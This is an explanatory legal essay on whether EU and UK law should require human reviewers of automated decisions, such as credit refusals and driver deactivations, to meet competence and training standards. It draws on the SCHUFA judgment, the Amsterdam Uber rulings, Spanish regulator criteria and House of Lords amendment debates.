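# Should the law set qualification and competence requirements for human reviewers of automated decisions?

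## What data protection law says about human review and about the reviewer

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan application or an employer's software rejects most of the applicants for a job. These systems work faster and at a larger scale than staff could, but they also get individual cases wrong, sometimes because the data about the person are false or out of date, and sometimes because the person is an exception to a pattern that holds for most people. A common legal remedy is to have a person, the human reviewer, consider the case before the decision takes effect, or to let the affected individual request a review afterwards. European law has contained a rule of this kind since 1995, but it contains much less detail on who the reviewer should be.

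The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A bank that scores its loan applicants is a controller, even if an outside firm wrote the software. Article 5(2), known as the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for following the regulation's basic principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to show that it does. Article 24 requires the controller to put suitable technical and organisational measures in place.

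The reviewer therefore has no separate standing in the GDPR. The reviewer acts for the controller, which is responsible if the reviewer approves a bad decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, argued that this link to the controller's responsibility is the main reason to involve a person. In their view, human intervention works poorly as an individual right and better as a procedure that helps controllers comply and prove that they have done so. The 1995 version of the rule supports their view, since it was rarely enforced and easy to circumvent.

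### Article 22 step by step

The central provision is Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, those in which no person played a meaningful part. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the company involved, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) listed three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply. There must be a decision. It must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. And it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

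The EU's data protection regulators had already given examples of such effects in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Cancelling a contract, denying child benefit and refusing entry to a country all have legal effects. Decisions about credit, jobs, health services or university places can have similarly significant effects, but most targeted advertising does not.

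Article 22(1) operates as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such a decision. The Article 29 Working Party read it that way in 2017, partly because the article makes an exception for people who have consented, and nobody can sensibly consent to processing and object to it at the same time. A minority of scholars disagreed, but the CJEU took the Working Party's view in 2023 and held that the individual does not need to invoke the prohibition. A controller must therefore comply for everyone it makes decisions about, including people who never complain.

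Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply where the decision draws on sensitive data, such as data about health.

The scope of the contract exception is disputed. The Article 29 Working Party wanted the controller to show that automation itself is necessary and that no effective but less intrusive method exists. Its example was an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one position. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, reads the exception more broadly. It says the decision must be necessary for the contract, but it does not matter whether a person could have made it by hand.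 A lender with a few dozen applications a week would struggle to justify deciding without human involvement under the Working Party's reading, but might not have to justify it under Helbing's.

When a controller bases an automated decision on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert complained in 2022 that the GDPR did not specify which safeguards are suitable for decisions based on legislation. The CJEU filled much of that gap a year later, holding that the legislation must provide at least the same three rights. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders, and Lazcoz and de Hert list missing Article 22(3) safeguards among the violations.

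### Prior review and review on request

Human review enters the GDPR at two points. Prior review happens before the decision takes effect. If the review is real, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Review on request happens afterwards, when a controller has lawfully made a solely automated decision under one of Article 22's exceptions and the affected person asks for a person to review it.

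*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles a human can have in an automated process. A "gate" is a human whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, and a "switch" is one who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A human who reviews each decision before it is made is a gate, while one who reviews decisions on request is more like a switch. These categories describe only the human's causal role. An employee who must click "confirm" before a refusal goes out is therefore a gate even if they click without thinking, but data protection law requires more than that.

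The quality of the prior reviewer determines which legal regime applies. Genuine prior review removes the special duties to tell people that an automated decision is taking place and to explain its logic. It also removes the right to human intervention afterwards because, according to Thomas Helbing, the review has already happened. The affected person usually cannot check whether the review was genuine. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that no individual right entitles people to learn of a reviewer whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22. Levitina (2024) adds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that without information about the automation, people can hardly detect a breach, let alone act on one. If the reviewer was unable to judge the cases, the controller has been making solely automated decisions, perhaps thousands of them, and the people affected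 have had neither the safeguards for such decisions nor a genuine review.

A poor reviewer does a different kind of damage when the review takes place at the person's request. Article 22 clearly applies, and the person knows that a review was due because he or she asked for it. The controller has failed to provide a safeguard, and the person can take the matter to the regulator. However, this safeguard only protects people who ask for it. The work is also closer to hearing an appeal than to checking a queue of files, and may call for different abilities. The Article 29 Working Party expects a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including whatever the person has added. According to Thomas Helbing, it is not enough to let people choose from pre-formulated statements; a reviewer has to consider what they submit, but may still confirm the original result.

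### "Authority and competence"

Article 22 of the GDPR does not describe the reviewer. The only description comes from the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines. For prior review, the Working Party wrote that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and that it should come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". For review on request, it similarly called for a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability". An employee who routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without actual influence on the result does not count as human oversight. The controller should also record the degree of human involvement, and at what stage it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

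"Authority" means that the reviewer must have the power to overturn the machine's result. "Competence" is less clear, because in EU legal English it often means legal power, which would make it nearly a synonym of "authority". The parallel passage uses "capability", which suggests that the regulators meant ability. They did not define either term, though, or say what training or experience would be enough. Their annex of good practice recommends audits of algorithms, quality checks, a named contact for queries and agreed timescales for reviews, but it does not cover how to prepare reviewers.

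Thomas Helbing's more concrete version of the test requires the case handler to have discretion and use it. It is not enough to check random samples, sort out only the obviously implausible results, scan documents or have helped to train the system. A tool that only proposes outcomes can still produce solely automated decisions if the handler regularly adopts its proposals unread, from time pressure or lack of expertise. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A high adoption rate suggests this problem but does not prove it, because the proposals may be good. Spain's data protection agency went further in 2024, when, according to Levitina, it stressed that any assessment of the degree of human intervention must take account of the reviewers' qualifications and diligence.

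None of this binds a court. The Article 29 Working Party was an independent advisory body, since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, and its guidelines interpret the GDPR without adding to it. They still carry weight. Lazcoz and de Hert found that case law had accepted the standard of meaningful intervention, although its content remained hard to pin down. A controller that ignores the guidelines runs a real risk, then, but a claimant who argues that the reviewer was untrained cannot point to an article of the GDPR that required training. Levitina draws the same conclusion: the regulation makes controllers accountable for meaningful human intervention and imposes no quality requirements on the human part of the decision. (The EU's AI Act does ask for competence and training in those who oversee high-risk systems, and the UK now has its own Articles 22A to 22D, which, as Mishcon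 de Reya's *Article 22a* shows, also turn on meaningful human involvement.)

### The SCHUFA judgment and the person who follows a score

SCHUFA is a German company that uses data about consumers to calculate the probability that they will repay a debt, and passes these scores to its business partners. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed to be wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with the company. OQ went to court, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice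 of the European Union.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's defence and held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) where the score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit. Otherwise the article would be easy to avoid, because the agency would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the score is produced.

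A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) noted that much depended on the facts supplied by the German court, which had found that a low score leads to refusal of a consumer's application for a bank loan in almost all cases.

So the score still falls under Article 22 when the employee who makes the final decision merely follows it. The judges looked at how the score influenced outcomes and did not examine the training or seniority of the bank's staff. The score therefore seems to keep its determining role whether an expert loan officer or a junior clerk turns down nearly everyone with a low score, and a rule about qualifications alone could not change that.

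Thomas Helbing observes, however, that the ruling does not define "determining", and that critics have faulted the judges for this. It is therefore unclear how often a bank must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive. Credit agencies have responded by contractually requiring their customers not to rely on the score solely or to a determining degree. This leaves the question with the bank, where the answer in practice depends on whether a competent person reviews the result on its merits and can change it.

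### The pending amendment

Proposed amendments to the GDPR have been before the EU legislature since 19 November 2025, when the European Commission published its draft Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the text of the regulation. They included changes to the structure of Article 22, which the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) saw as weakening the safeguard. These changes soon met resistance among the member states. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because the Article 22 amendments appeared to have been removed.

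The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 in its summary of that position, though both cover pseudonymised data, scientific research, breach notification and several other points. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by late November. The AI part of the same package was adopted in June 2026, but the data protection part is not yet law, so as of December 2026 Article 22 remains as the legislature adopted it in 2016.

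### A refused loan

Suppose a man applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to replace his van. The bank's system combines his form, his account history and a credit score, and rejects his application.

If a bank's website refuses a loan application within seconds, without human involvement, the decision is solely automated. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover. The bank needs one of the three exceptions, most likely the one for decisions necessary for a contract. It must tell applicants that the decision is automated and explain the logic. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (summarised by Thomas Helbing), that the explanation must let applicants understand which of their data the bank used and how. They can then ask for a human reviewer and point out, for example,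 that the arrears on their file belong to someone else with the same name. The reviewer must consider the case seriously but does not have to grant the loan.

Now suppose that a loan officer opens the file before any answer goes out, notices the odd entry, phones the applicant and decides for herself. Article 22 then no longer applies. The applicant keeps his ordinary GDPR rights to see and correct his data, but if she refuses him, he has no right under that article to a second human review.

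A third bank also employs a loan officer, who sees the score, a recommendation and a button, and has a few seconds for each file. The process chart looks the same as the second bank's, but in law the refusal is probably as automated as at the first bank, except that here nobody has told the applicant. The third bank differs from the second in facts about the officer and her working conditions, most of which the GDPR does not address.

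| Matter | What the GDPR fixes | What it leaves to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The bank answers for the decision and must be able to demonstrate compliance | Which employee or contractor does the review |
| Rights after a solely automated refusal | Information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to state a view and to contest the result | The design of the procedure |
| Reviewer's training | No specific rule | Whether there is any, and in what |
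| Reviewer's subject knowledge | No specific rule; the guidelines ask for "competence" | Whether the reviewer understands lending, the scoring system, or both |
| Time | No specific rule | Minutes per file and files per day |
| Record | A general duty to prove compliance | What the reviewer writes down in each case |

The last row matters most in a dispute. If a regulator asked the third bank to show that its officer's involvement was meaningful, the bank would naturally point to her training file, her caseload and her notes on the application. The accountability principle gives the bank a reason to keep such records, but no provision of the GDPR specifies them.

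## The case for qualification and training standards in law

Anna Levitina, a technology and data protection lawyer and doctoral researcher in Barcelona, considers the GDPR's lack of rules about human reviewers a defect. She points out that a controller is not the same as the person who reviews decisions on its behalf. The regulation places duties on a bank, for example, but the bank acts through a loan officer, who may know little about lending, trust the software too much or too little, or be prejudiced. The bank's liability gives it a reason to choose the officer well, but does not define what makes an officer suitable.

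Levitina proposes that controllers treat the software and the reviewer as two parts of one decision process. A bank that tests its scoring model before using it, and monitors it afterwards, should likewise decide in advance what its loan officers need to know, write this down, and check from time to time whether they review well.

### The argument in steps

Levitina does not set out the argument formally, but it seems to run as follows:

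1. The GDPR relies on human reviewers to protect people from wrong or unfair automated decisions.
2. A reviewer who is unable to judge the case gives little protection.
3. Many controllers will not appoint and train able reviewers unless a rule makes them.
4. The people affected cannot make up for this, because they neither choose the reviewer nor see the reviewer's work.
5. Documented standards would improve reviews, or would at least help regulators and courts to identify bad ones.
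6. The law should therefore require controllers to have documented standards for reviewers.

Protection from error is only one of the GDPR's reasons for relying on human reviewers. Lazcoz and de Hert found two separate concerns in the European Commission's preparatory papers for the 1995 directive. One was that people would lose their influence over decisions about them if organisations decided on the basis of a data profile alone. The other was that decision-makers would give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software and abdicate their responsibility. Qualifications matter more for the second concern. A loan officer who does not understand a credit score can do little except follow it. An applicant who mainly wants a hearing needs a reviewer who will listen and has the power to act, and it is less obvious that that reviewer needs a formal qualification.

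The claim that review requires ability is also sound, though ability may not be enough. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who doubted that a person with limited capacity for data analysis could justify overriding a result that a system derived from complex relations between many datasets. If she is right about a particular system, no realistic amount of training will make its reviewers effective, and the controller may need a simpler system.

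The claim about how controllers behave has the least support. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which controllers care more about appearing to comply than about protecting people, but her paper is a legal analysis and contains no data on who reviews automated decisions or how organisations select them. There is still some reason to expect the problem. Lazcoz and de Hert quote a study for the European Parliament by Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia, who thought people were unlikely to review a decision properly when the review costs more than the decision matters to the decision-maker. An €8,000 loan matters very little to a bank, even when it matters a great deal to a man who needs a van. But a bank loses interest payments when it wrongly refuses good customers, so it has some commercial reason to employ competent loan officers. A platform with plenty of drivers waiting to join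 has less reason to worry about wrongly dismissing one.

Levitina does not test whether standards would improve review, which is an empirical question about training and expertise. The more modest claim, that standards would make bad reviews easier to identify, could be true even if they did not improve review.

### What the affected person can see

Licensing laws for doctors and electricians usually rest on the idea that customers cannot judge the quality of the work. The subject of an automated decision is in a weaker position, because a patient can go to another doctor, but an applicant refused by a bank has to accept whichever reviewer the bank provides. The applicant has, in Levitina's words, "no influence over" the quality of the human part of the decision.

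The applicant also cannot infer much from the result. Levitina notes that people rarely have access to similar decisions about others, which they would need to tell whether the controller treats like cases alike. Similarly, Lazcoz and de Hert argue that nobody can tell from a single decision whether a reviewer suffers from automation bias. A loan officer who confirms one refusal may have agreed with the software after careful thought. If she confirms 2,000 refusals in a row, this becomes harder to believe, but only the bank has the other 1,999 files. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore reject Guido Noto La Diega's view that one can assess only case by case whether human intervention is meaningful.

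A nominal reviewer makes the applicant's position worse, because a decision that seems to fall outside Article 22 may come without the explanation that could have revealed the problem. In three April 2023 judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Metikoš disagreed, since an algorithm can have a crucial influence on a decision that a person formally makes, and preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which upheld a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

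If using a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 and so removes a person's special rights, the controller ought to be able to show that the reviewer was an adequate substitute for those rights. This argument supports requiring reviewers to meet a standard before a decision can fall outside Article 22, but it supports a duty of disclosure at least as well. Levitina would have controllers tell people about automation in every case, and describe how much a human contributed and how the human and the software interacted. Disclosure would give the applicant a reason to ask questions, but judging the answers would still require a standard.

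### The Uber drivers' case

One of the three Amsterdam judgments concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's explanation that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's findings. On this description, people had reviewed each driver's case before the account was closed, and Article 22 did not apply.

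In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court concluded from Uber's description of its process that there had been meaningful human intervention. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber told the court that a specialised team investigated each signal on the basis of protocols and "its own knowledge and experience", and closed an account only if two employees agreed.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision for three of the four drivers. It found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. The court weighed the reviewers' qualifications. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases in support of the drivers, quotes the judges' observation that Uber had not made clear the employees' "qualifications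 and level of knowledge". The judges then concluded that there was too little evidence of actual human intervention.

Other facts counted against Uber. Its employees had made the decisions remotely from an office in Kraków, and, as BDK Advokati reports, the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them state their view. The fourth driver lost. Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. BDK Advokati mentions no inquiry into the interviewer's training. The court therefore seems to have treated qualifications as one kind of evidence of a genuine review, not as a legal requirement.

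The case supports the argument for documented standards in one important respect. Uber gave both courts broadly the same account of an experienced team with a set procedure, but only the District Court accepted the team's expertise without proof. A rule that controllers must record their reviewers' qualifications would have removed this difference, because Uber would have had to produce the records or admit that it had none. It would also have helped the drivers earlier. One of Uber's emails about the accusations dates from August 2020, almost three years before the appeal judgment, and few people can afford to be without work while they wait for a court to examine a company's claims about its staff.

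The case also supports the view that new rules are unnecessary, because the judges asked about qualifications though no statute required them to. They relied on the existing GDPR, under which the controller must prove its compliance.

Existing law is also sufficient when no one reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the investigation, says that Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence" of human intervention in these deactivations, so it did not need to consider whether a reviewer was qualified. Standards for reviewers would matter most in cases like the one in Amsterdam, where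 the controller can name people who looked at the file.

### What a controller would write down

Most of the documents Levitina has in mind already exist in some form. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for this kind of decision-making. The AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes the risks to people's rights and the planned safeguards, including human oversight. She would add information about the reviewers to both assessments.

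| Document | Present legal basis | What Levitina would add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | GDPR Article 24, on organisational measures | The qualifications and skills that reviewers need, performance standards, and a procedure for assessing reviewers |
| Data protection impact assessment | GDPR Article 35 | The requirements for reviewers and a review of their performance |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Act Article 27 | Detailed job descriptions, periodic assessments, continuing training, and provision for second opinions |
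| Audit trail of interventions | GDPR Article 5(2), the accountability principle | The reviewer's reasons for intervening and the consequences he or she expected |

A bank's job description for loan officers might require a year's experience in consumer lending and a working knowledge of how the scoring system treats missing data. The training record would show when each officer learned about the latest version of the system. A senior colleague might re-examine a sample of each officer's files every quarter, and the bank would report the results in its impact assessment. A regulator who doubted that the officers' reviews were genuine could then check whether the people the bank had employed met its requirements.

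The impact assessment is a good place for this information because a controller cannot avoid the assessment by adding a nominal reviewer. As Lazcoz and de Hert note, the part of Article 35 that corresponds to Article 22 omits the word "solely". It requires an assessment for systematic and extensive evaluations of people that lead to legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person, such as a bank's loan officer, takes part in the decision.

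Lazcoz and de Hert consider human intervention meaningful when the controller can demonstrate, through the assessment, that the people it has assigned contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. If the assessment shows that reviewers routinely apply the machine's results, or do not make decisions fairer or more accurate, the controller should try a different division of work between people and software. If nothing helps, the decisions are solely automated, and the controller must either come within one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) or stop making them. An honest assessment could therefore force a controller to reorganise its work or stop, which is a reason to doubt that every controller will write one. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that these assessments are mainly a form of self-assessment, subject to possible control by the regulator. A controller that reports on its own reviewers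 may well produce only paperwork.

Their account of accountability, though, strongly supports documentation and periodic assessment but gives weaker support to a fixed list of credentials. They describe the reviewer's authority and competence as matters of a "more static formal-institutional character" and say that the remaining requirements need continuing assessment. For example, a controller can check once that a loan officer has the right experience and the power to approve loans, but it has to keep checking that she still reads the files. They also emphasise that the GDPR leaves controllers considerable discretion and imposes no particular model of human intervention.

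### The Spanish authority's criteria

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, has already attempted a more detailed standard. Its March 2024 blog post *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends that controllers assess four aspects of a person's involvement.

The agency calls the first of these competence, by which it means authority. Its example is a prison officer handling an inmate's parole application, where the report includes an algorithmic prediction of the risk of reoffending. The officer may understand the prediction but has no power to change it or the judge's decision. The same word is ambiguous in the 2017 guidelines because it can also have this narrow legal sense.

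The agency therefore deals with ability separately, as "preparation and training". The reviewer must be able to evaluate the decision and the factors behind it, and must know what the automated system can and cannot do. For an automated medical diagnosis, the reviewer would be a health professional in the relevant specialty. In other cases, the reviewer needs basic training and knowledge of how the particular kind of decision works in practice. The agency does not name a course or certificate. It would be difficult to name one for all reviewers, probably because jobs as different as radiologist and loan officer have almost no training in common.

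Reviewers may also lack independence or diligence. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage employees from questioning it, or limit how many decisions they may dispute. Employees may fear that a challenge will harm them or others. The agency also warns that reviewers and their supervisors may defer to the machine as an authority. It recommends reviewing the process continuously, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

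The last group of criteria covers the means to do the job. Reviewers need the opportunity to intervene before the decision takes effect, information about the case and the system, suitable software, and time. The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who oversees decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

Of the four criteria, a qualification requirement would normally cover only preparation and training. A controller could meet that requirement and still give well-qualified reviewers an impossible workload or penalise them for disagreeing with the software. A useful legal standard would therefore have to cover reviewers' working conditions as well as their qualifications. This is a reason to widen the standard, not necessarily to reject it, because caseloads and override limits are easier to document and inspect than most of a reviewer's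 abilities.

The Spanish criteria are a regulator's non-binding advice on how to apply a phrase from the 2017 guidelines. They still show that a data protection authority can give "competent" a fairly detailed meaning for reviewers without waiting for the legislature.

### Moral character

Levitina wants standards to cover the reviewer's "moral character" as well as competence and knowledge. She hopes for reviewers who act with integrity, prudence, impartiality, sound moral judgement and benevolence, and who can recognise and reduce their own biases. Her concern with character is sensible, because an expert loan officer may dislike applicants from a certain neighbourhood, and more training in credit scoring would only help her find better excuses for refusing them.

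It is much less clear how a law could apply the criterion. Some professions have character requirements, but their regulators generally look for evidence of bad character, such as a conviction for fraud or a record of professional misconduct. These checks can exclude a few clearly unsuitable people but cannot show that the others are prudent or benevolent, and Levitina does not propose a test that would. If the law still required employers to judge their staff's benevolence, they would have to rely on impressions, which could introduce the biases she wants to remove.

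Benevolence and impartiality may also conflict. A benevolent reviewer might approve a loan for a sympathetic applicant after refusing a less likeable one with the same finances, whereas an impartial reviewer would treat them alike. The person affected by an automated decision has a claim to fair treatment, but probably not to the reviewer's kindness.

Rules about conduct can achieve some of what Levitina wants from reviewers' character. A controller can bar employees from reviewing decisions about relatives or business partners, compare how reviewers treat different groups of applicants, and refrain from paying bonuses for fast confirmations. It can also protect reviewers who report problems with the system, as Levitina recommends. These measures come close to the Spanish agency's criterion of independence and diligence, and an inspector could check them without judging anyone's character.

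### The data protection officer and the form of a legal duty

The GDPR already sets a competence requirement for data protection officers, whom many controllers must appoint to advise them on the law and monitor their compliance. Article 37(5) requires controllers to choose an officer with suitable professional qualities, especially expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and the ability to carry out the role. Controllers must also publish the officer's contact details and send them to the regulator. The GDPR has no equivalent rules for the employee who decides whether to overturn an automated loan refusal, and the applicant may never learn who that employee is.

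The comparison with data protection officers has limits. Their work is broadly similar everywhere, so the law can name the field in which they need expertise. They also need a degree of independence from the controller because they monitor it, whereas reviewers make decisions on its behalf. An organisation typically has one officer but may have hundreds of reviewers, so a similar requirement for reviewers could cost much more.

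However, the comparison does answer the objection that a law on qualifications has to prescribe degrees or licences. Article 37(5) states what the officer must know, without requiring a degree or licence, and leaves the controller to decide whether a candidate knows it and, if necessary, to prove it. A rule for reviewers could similarly require knowledge of the type of decision and of the automated system.

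The data protection officer could also help to enforce standards for reviewers. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer's tasks include monitoring the training of staff involved in processing personal data, which would cover reviewers, although the article does not specify what their training should contain. Levitina suggests that the officer could ensure that the controller's procedures include quality requirements, and could give a second opinion on difficult cases. She adds that this depends on the officer's own competence, so a law that relied entirely on the officer would still have to ensure that the officer was competent.

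Many of Levitina's recommendations do not require new law. She mainly addresses controllers and deployers, and says it would be prudent for them to adopt internal policies on qualifications and to assess their reviewers regularly. She says more firmly that the data protection impact assessment must include an assessment of the reviewers, and she wants to expand the existing legal duties to inform people about automation. She does not ask for a licence, a compulsory examination or a register of reviewers, so anyone who cites her paper in support of such measures needs further arguments.

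Levitina accepts that her programme faces organisational, economic and staffing constraints, and that reviewers will report problems only where the workplace allows them to speak openly. She also accepts that deployers may do only the minimum "without legal mandates for specific measures", which supports turning her recommendations into legislation. If this prediction is right, the controllers that adopt voluntary standards will mostly be those that already take review seriously and need the standards least. A bank that wants a person to click "confirm" will not write the job descriptions.

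Competence requirements for reviewers could be introduced through guidelines or legislation. The European Data Protection Board could issue guidelines on what impact assessments should say about reviewers, which would be quick but would not bind the courts. Lazcoz and de Hert asked the Board for new guidelines on meaningful intervention, and also proposed adding the word "meaningful" to Article 22. The legislature could go further and add a competence requirement to the article, as some members of the House of Lords tried to do in the UK. The AI Act provides a precedent, because Article 26 requires organisations using a system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it. The Commission's draft had mentioned competence and training only in a recital, the explanatory part of a law, as Lazcoz and de Hert pointed out in 2022. Levitina still fears that the duty will have no practical effect,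 because organisations are not expressly required to show that their overseers are competent.

Her criticism suggests that a duty to keep and produce evidence matters more than the adjective the law uses to describe the reviewer. If the law had contained a rule modelled on Article 37(5) and had also required controllers to record why they considered each reviewer suitable, the Amsterdam judges could have found a breach as soon as Uber failed to produce that record. Under the present law, they had to treat the missing information as a reason to doubt that a genuine human review had happened.

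## The case for leaving the choice of reviewer to controllers and guidance

Opponents of a statutory standard think that the accountability principle already achieves most of what Levitina wants, and that the regulator can publish guidance for controllers that need help. They can cite the Amsterdam judgment against Uber, which the court reached without a statutory list of qualifications.

One reason to keep the details out of the law is that automated decisions differ so much. *What is ADM?* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes the examples of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency and an insurer's system that sets premiums by inferring from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive. A doctor or nurse could sensibly check the hospital's system. The insurer needs someone who understands pricing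 and is perhaps also sceptical that posts reveal much about driving.

Such differences count against requiring a particular degree or certificate. They count much less against an open standard that legally requires the use of reviewers with the "necessary" competence, because what is necessary can vary with the decision.

A regulator can also revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. When the House of Lords debated changes to the UK GDPR in December 2024, Lord Holmes of Richmond remarked that this was the third version of the data bill in just over three years (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, complained in its *Policy briefing* (2025) that the bill's provisions dated from before ChatGPT. A detailed syllabus for reviewers in the first version of the bill would probably have left out language models.

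The controller also knows the work. A bank, for example, knows which applications are complicated, what its loan officers have already learned and where its scoring system tends to go wrong. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose, who had handled an earlier version of the bill as a Conservative minister, argued that controllers should decide whether human involvement was meaningful and the courts should settle disputes. He wanted the government to publish guidance and leave companies free to apply it to their own circumstances.

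### Three amendments about the reviewer

Clause 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Bill replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU, with four new articles. When peers discussed the clause on 16 December 2024, three of the proposed amendments concerned the reviewer's ability.

| Amendment | Proposed by | What the reviewer would need | Where it would have applied |
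|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) and Lord Knight of Weymouth (Labour) | "necessary competence, training, authority to alter the decision and analytical understanding of the data" | Article 22A of the UK GDPR, on prior review |
| 118 | Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham (Conservatives), with Lord Knight | "sufficient competency and authority" | Apparently the law enforcement rules, on review on request |
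| 123B | Lord Holmes of Richmond (Conservative) | Training, capabilities and authority, as he described it | Apparently a separate clause |

The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments* places two similar proposals, Amendments 110 and 118, in different parts of the clause. Amendment 110 would have added a paragraph to Article 22A, which defines a solely automated decision. If a bank had used a loan officer without the necessary competence, its decision would have counted as solely automated. Amendment 118 would have added words on page 97 of the bill, shortly after two proposals about consent on page 96. The minister referred to law enforcement when answering those two proposals, so Amendment 118 seems to have belonged to the parallel rules for the police and similar bodies in the Data Protection Act 2018.

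Nobody mentioned this when discussing Amendment 118. Camrose spoke about people in general who ask for human intervention and then find that the reviewer cannot understand or correct the problem. The scope of Amendment 123B is unclear for another reason. Clement-Jones said it covered employees who use automated decision systems, while Holmes said it covered the staff who explain such decisions to the people affected.

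The amendments therefore left a gap. If a bank's website refused a loan and the applicant asked for a person to review the decision, Amendment 110 would not have helped, because it dealt only with the human involvement that prevents a decision from being solely automated. Amendment 118 apparently applied only to police forces, so it would not have helped either. At most, the applicant could have relied on Amendment 123B.

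Lord Kamall described how an airline's unprepared staff were no help to him as a customer. The airline let him through security with a new boarding pass and then refused him at the gate. Four or five employees failed for two hours to explain why, and the airline later told him only that a flag had gone off in its system.

### The minister's reply

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch answered for the Labour government. Her position was awkward because, as Clement-Jones reminded her, she had tabled Amendment 110 herself to the previous government's bill while in opposition.

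She told him that the new articles already ruled out tick-box involvement, and quoted the ICO's existing guidance that a person's involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. This did not fully address the amendment's point, because a reviewer can work hard on a file and still not understand it.

On Amendments 118 and 123B, she agreed that reviewers should be competent and have the authority to correct a wrong outcome, but she saw "no need to specify the qualifications of human reviewers" because the ICO's guidance already explained how to manage requests for review. She qualified this with "currently", which left the government free to change its position.

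The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests, since no speaker defended incompetent reviewers. Camrose, who made the clearest case for leaving decisions to controllers, also thought that human intervention would be nearly pointless without the words he proposed in Amendment 118. He asked the minister whether the key was to ensure that reviewers were suitably qualified, through either a definition or guidelines. She replied that the ICO would update its guidance after the bill passed. They still disagreed about whether competence should appear in the statute or only in the regulator's guidance.

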